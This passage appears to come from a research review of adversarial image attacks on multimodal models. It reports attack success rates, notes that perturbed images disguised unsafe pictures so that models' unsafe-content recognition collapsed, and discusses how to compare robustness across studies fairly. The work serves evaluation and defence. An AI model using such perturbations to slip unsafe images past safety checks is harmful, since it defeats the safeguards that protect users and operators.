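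All these attacks used a fairly large budget. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller ones on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Their attack's success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. They also used the attack to disguise unsafe pictures. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the pictures as unsafe before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65.7% to 1.0%.

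Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it from the attack. Against GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning effort, though the increase could be due to chance.

These are outside tests of complete products. The testers can't tell whether a company trained its encoder on attacked images, filters uploads or does neither, so they can't credit a low attack success rate to any particular defence. A company's own published rate would have the same limitation unless the company named the defence and reported the rate without it.

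### Comparing scores from two studies

Dividing a model's attacked score by its clean score gives the share of performance it keeps, which seems like a fair way to compare models across studies. Take the two web-scale robust encoders, each in a LLaVA without adversarial instruction tuning, and their COCO scores at 8/255. *Double Visual Defense* reports 76.4 under attack and 120.1 on clean images for ΔCLIP, so

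$$\frac{76.4}{120.1} = 0.64.$$

Malik and colleagues report 53.1 and 120.3 for AdvXLCLIP-L, which gives 0.44. On these figures, ΔCLIP looks much more robust.

Both studies also tested FARE, however. It kept 0.28 of its score in *Double Visual Defense* and only 0.16 in the tests by Malik and colleagues, which suggests that the second test was harder. Relative to FARE in the same study, ΔCLIP kept 2.2 times as much and AdvXLCLIP-L kept 2.7 times as much, so the order reverses. Neither order is reliable, for several reasons:

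- The attacks are similar in outline but separate procedures.
- The FARE encoders differ, because Malik and colleagues retrained theirs at a higher image resolution.
- ΔCLIP is a larger network than AdvXLCLIP-L, and its training ended at the test budget.
- The encoders learned from different data, and the two teams trained LLaVA and chose test images separately.

The ratio also doesn't show how well a model performs without an attack. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 keeps 0.15 of its COCO score, almost the same share as FARE, although its captions for clean images score 77 and FARE's score 109.

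The ratios can agree closely when the encoders and attack match. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) gives 0.15 for FARE and 0.43 for AdvXL-G under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, while Malik and colleagues' figures give 0.16 and 0.42. But results can differ even when the attack has the same name. M-Attack-v2 at 16/255 succeeded against GPT-5.4 46.5% of the time in Nie and colleagues' tests and 38.3% in Jia and colleagues'. The two teams drew their 1,000 source images from the same collection, but chose target pictures separately and built the attack on different sets of public encoders.

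### A matched experiment

To separate architecture from training, researchers would need to build every combination of the two under the same conditions. Every model would use the same language model and training data, and every attack the same $\varepsilon$. Let $s_{a,t}$ be the score under attack of architecture $a$ with training $t$, where 0 stands for the ordinary choice and 1 for the alternative. The effect of architecture without adversarial training is $s_{1,0} - s_{0,0}$, and the effect of training on the ordinary architecture is $s_{0,1} - s_{0,0}$. The quantity

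$$(s_{1,1} - s_{1,0}) - (s_{0,1} - s_{0,0})$$

shows whether adversarial training helps one architecture more than the other. A codebook, for example, might do little alone but make adversarial training more effective.

The table shows which combinations researchers have tested in some form.

| Design | Ordinary training | Encoder fine-tuned on attacked images | Encoder pretrained on attacked images | Pretrained encoder plus adversarial instruction tuning |
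|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with projection | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Encoder with cross-attention | tested | tested | tested | empty |
| Discrete image tokenizer | tested | tested | empty | empty |

Malik and colleagues fill the whole first row, using the same encoder architecture and 7-billion-parameter language model. They also cover three cells of the second row by placing CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L in OpenFlamingo, but they report only the average of clean and attacked scores, which does not show how much the attack lowered performance. The work on UniTok and TiTok fills the two tokenizer cells. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' 2024 tests add several encoders and resolutions to the first column. Models with no separate encoder would need their own row, which appears to be empty.

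Comparing results within a row gives a fair idea of what training does, but comparing them within a column doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and UniTok-MLLM also differ in their language models and training data, and the teams used different attacks.

Even the first row's comparison is imperfect, because LLaVA had not been trained on FARE's vectors. In Malik and colleagues' transfer tests, fine-tuning LLaVA on those vectors raised its clean COCO score from 108.7 to 117.9, but raised its score under attack at 8/255 only from 17.9 to 19.1. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 53.1 under the same attack, so the missing fine-tuning explains very little of the gap.

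Attack effort is harder to hold fixed than $\varepsilon$. A hundred steps may be enough for a projection model but far too few for a tokenizer, where the attacker also has to work around the rounding. A fair protocol would give every model the same sequence of attacks and computing budget, add one attack designed for its architecture, and check that doubling the steps no longer lowers the score. It would also test each model on adversarial images made for the others, because the white-box attack is failing if those images do more damage.

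With 500 test questions and accuracy near 30%, the standard error is about two percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. With 5,000 questions, it would be about 0.6 points. Repeating training with different random seeds would show how much scores vary between otherwise identical models.

The smallest useful version needs four models, pairing each encoder (CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L) with each connector (projection and cross-attention) and using the same language model throughout. Both encoders are public, so no one would have to repeat the compute-intensive adversarial pretraining.
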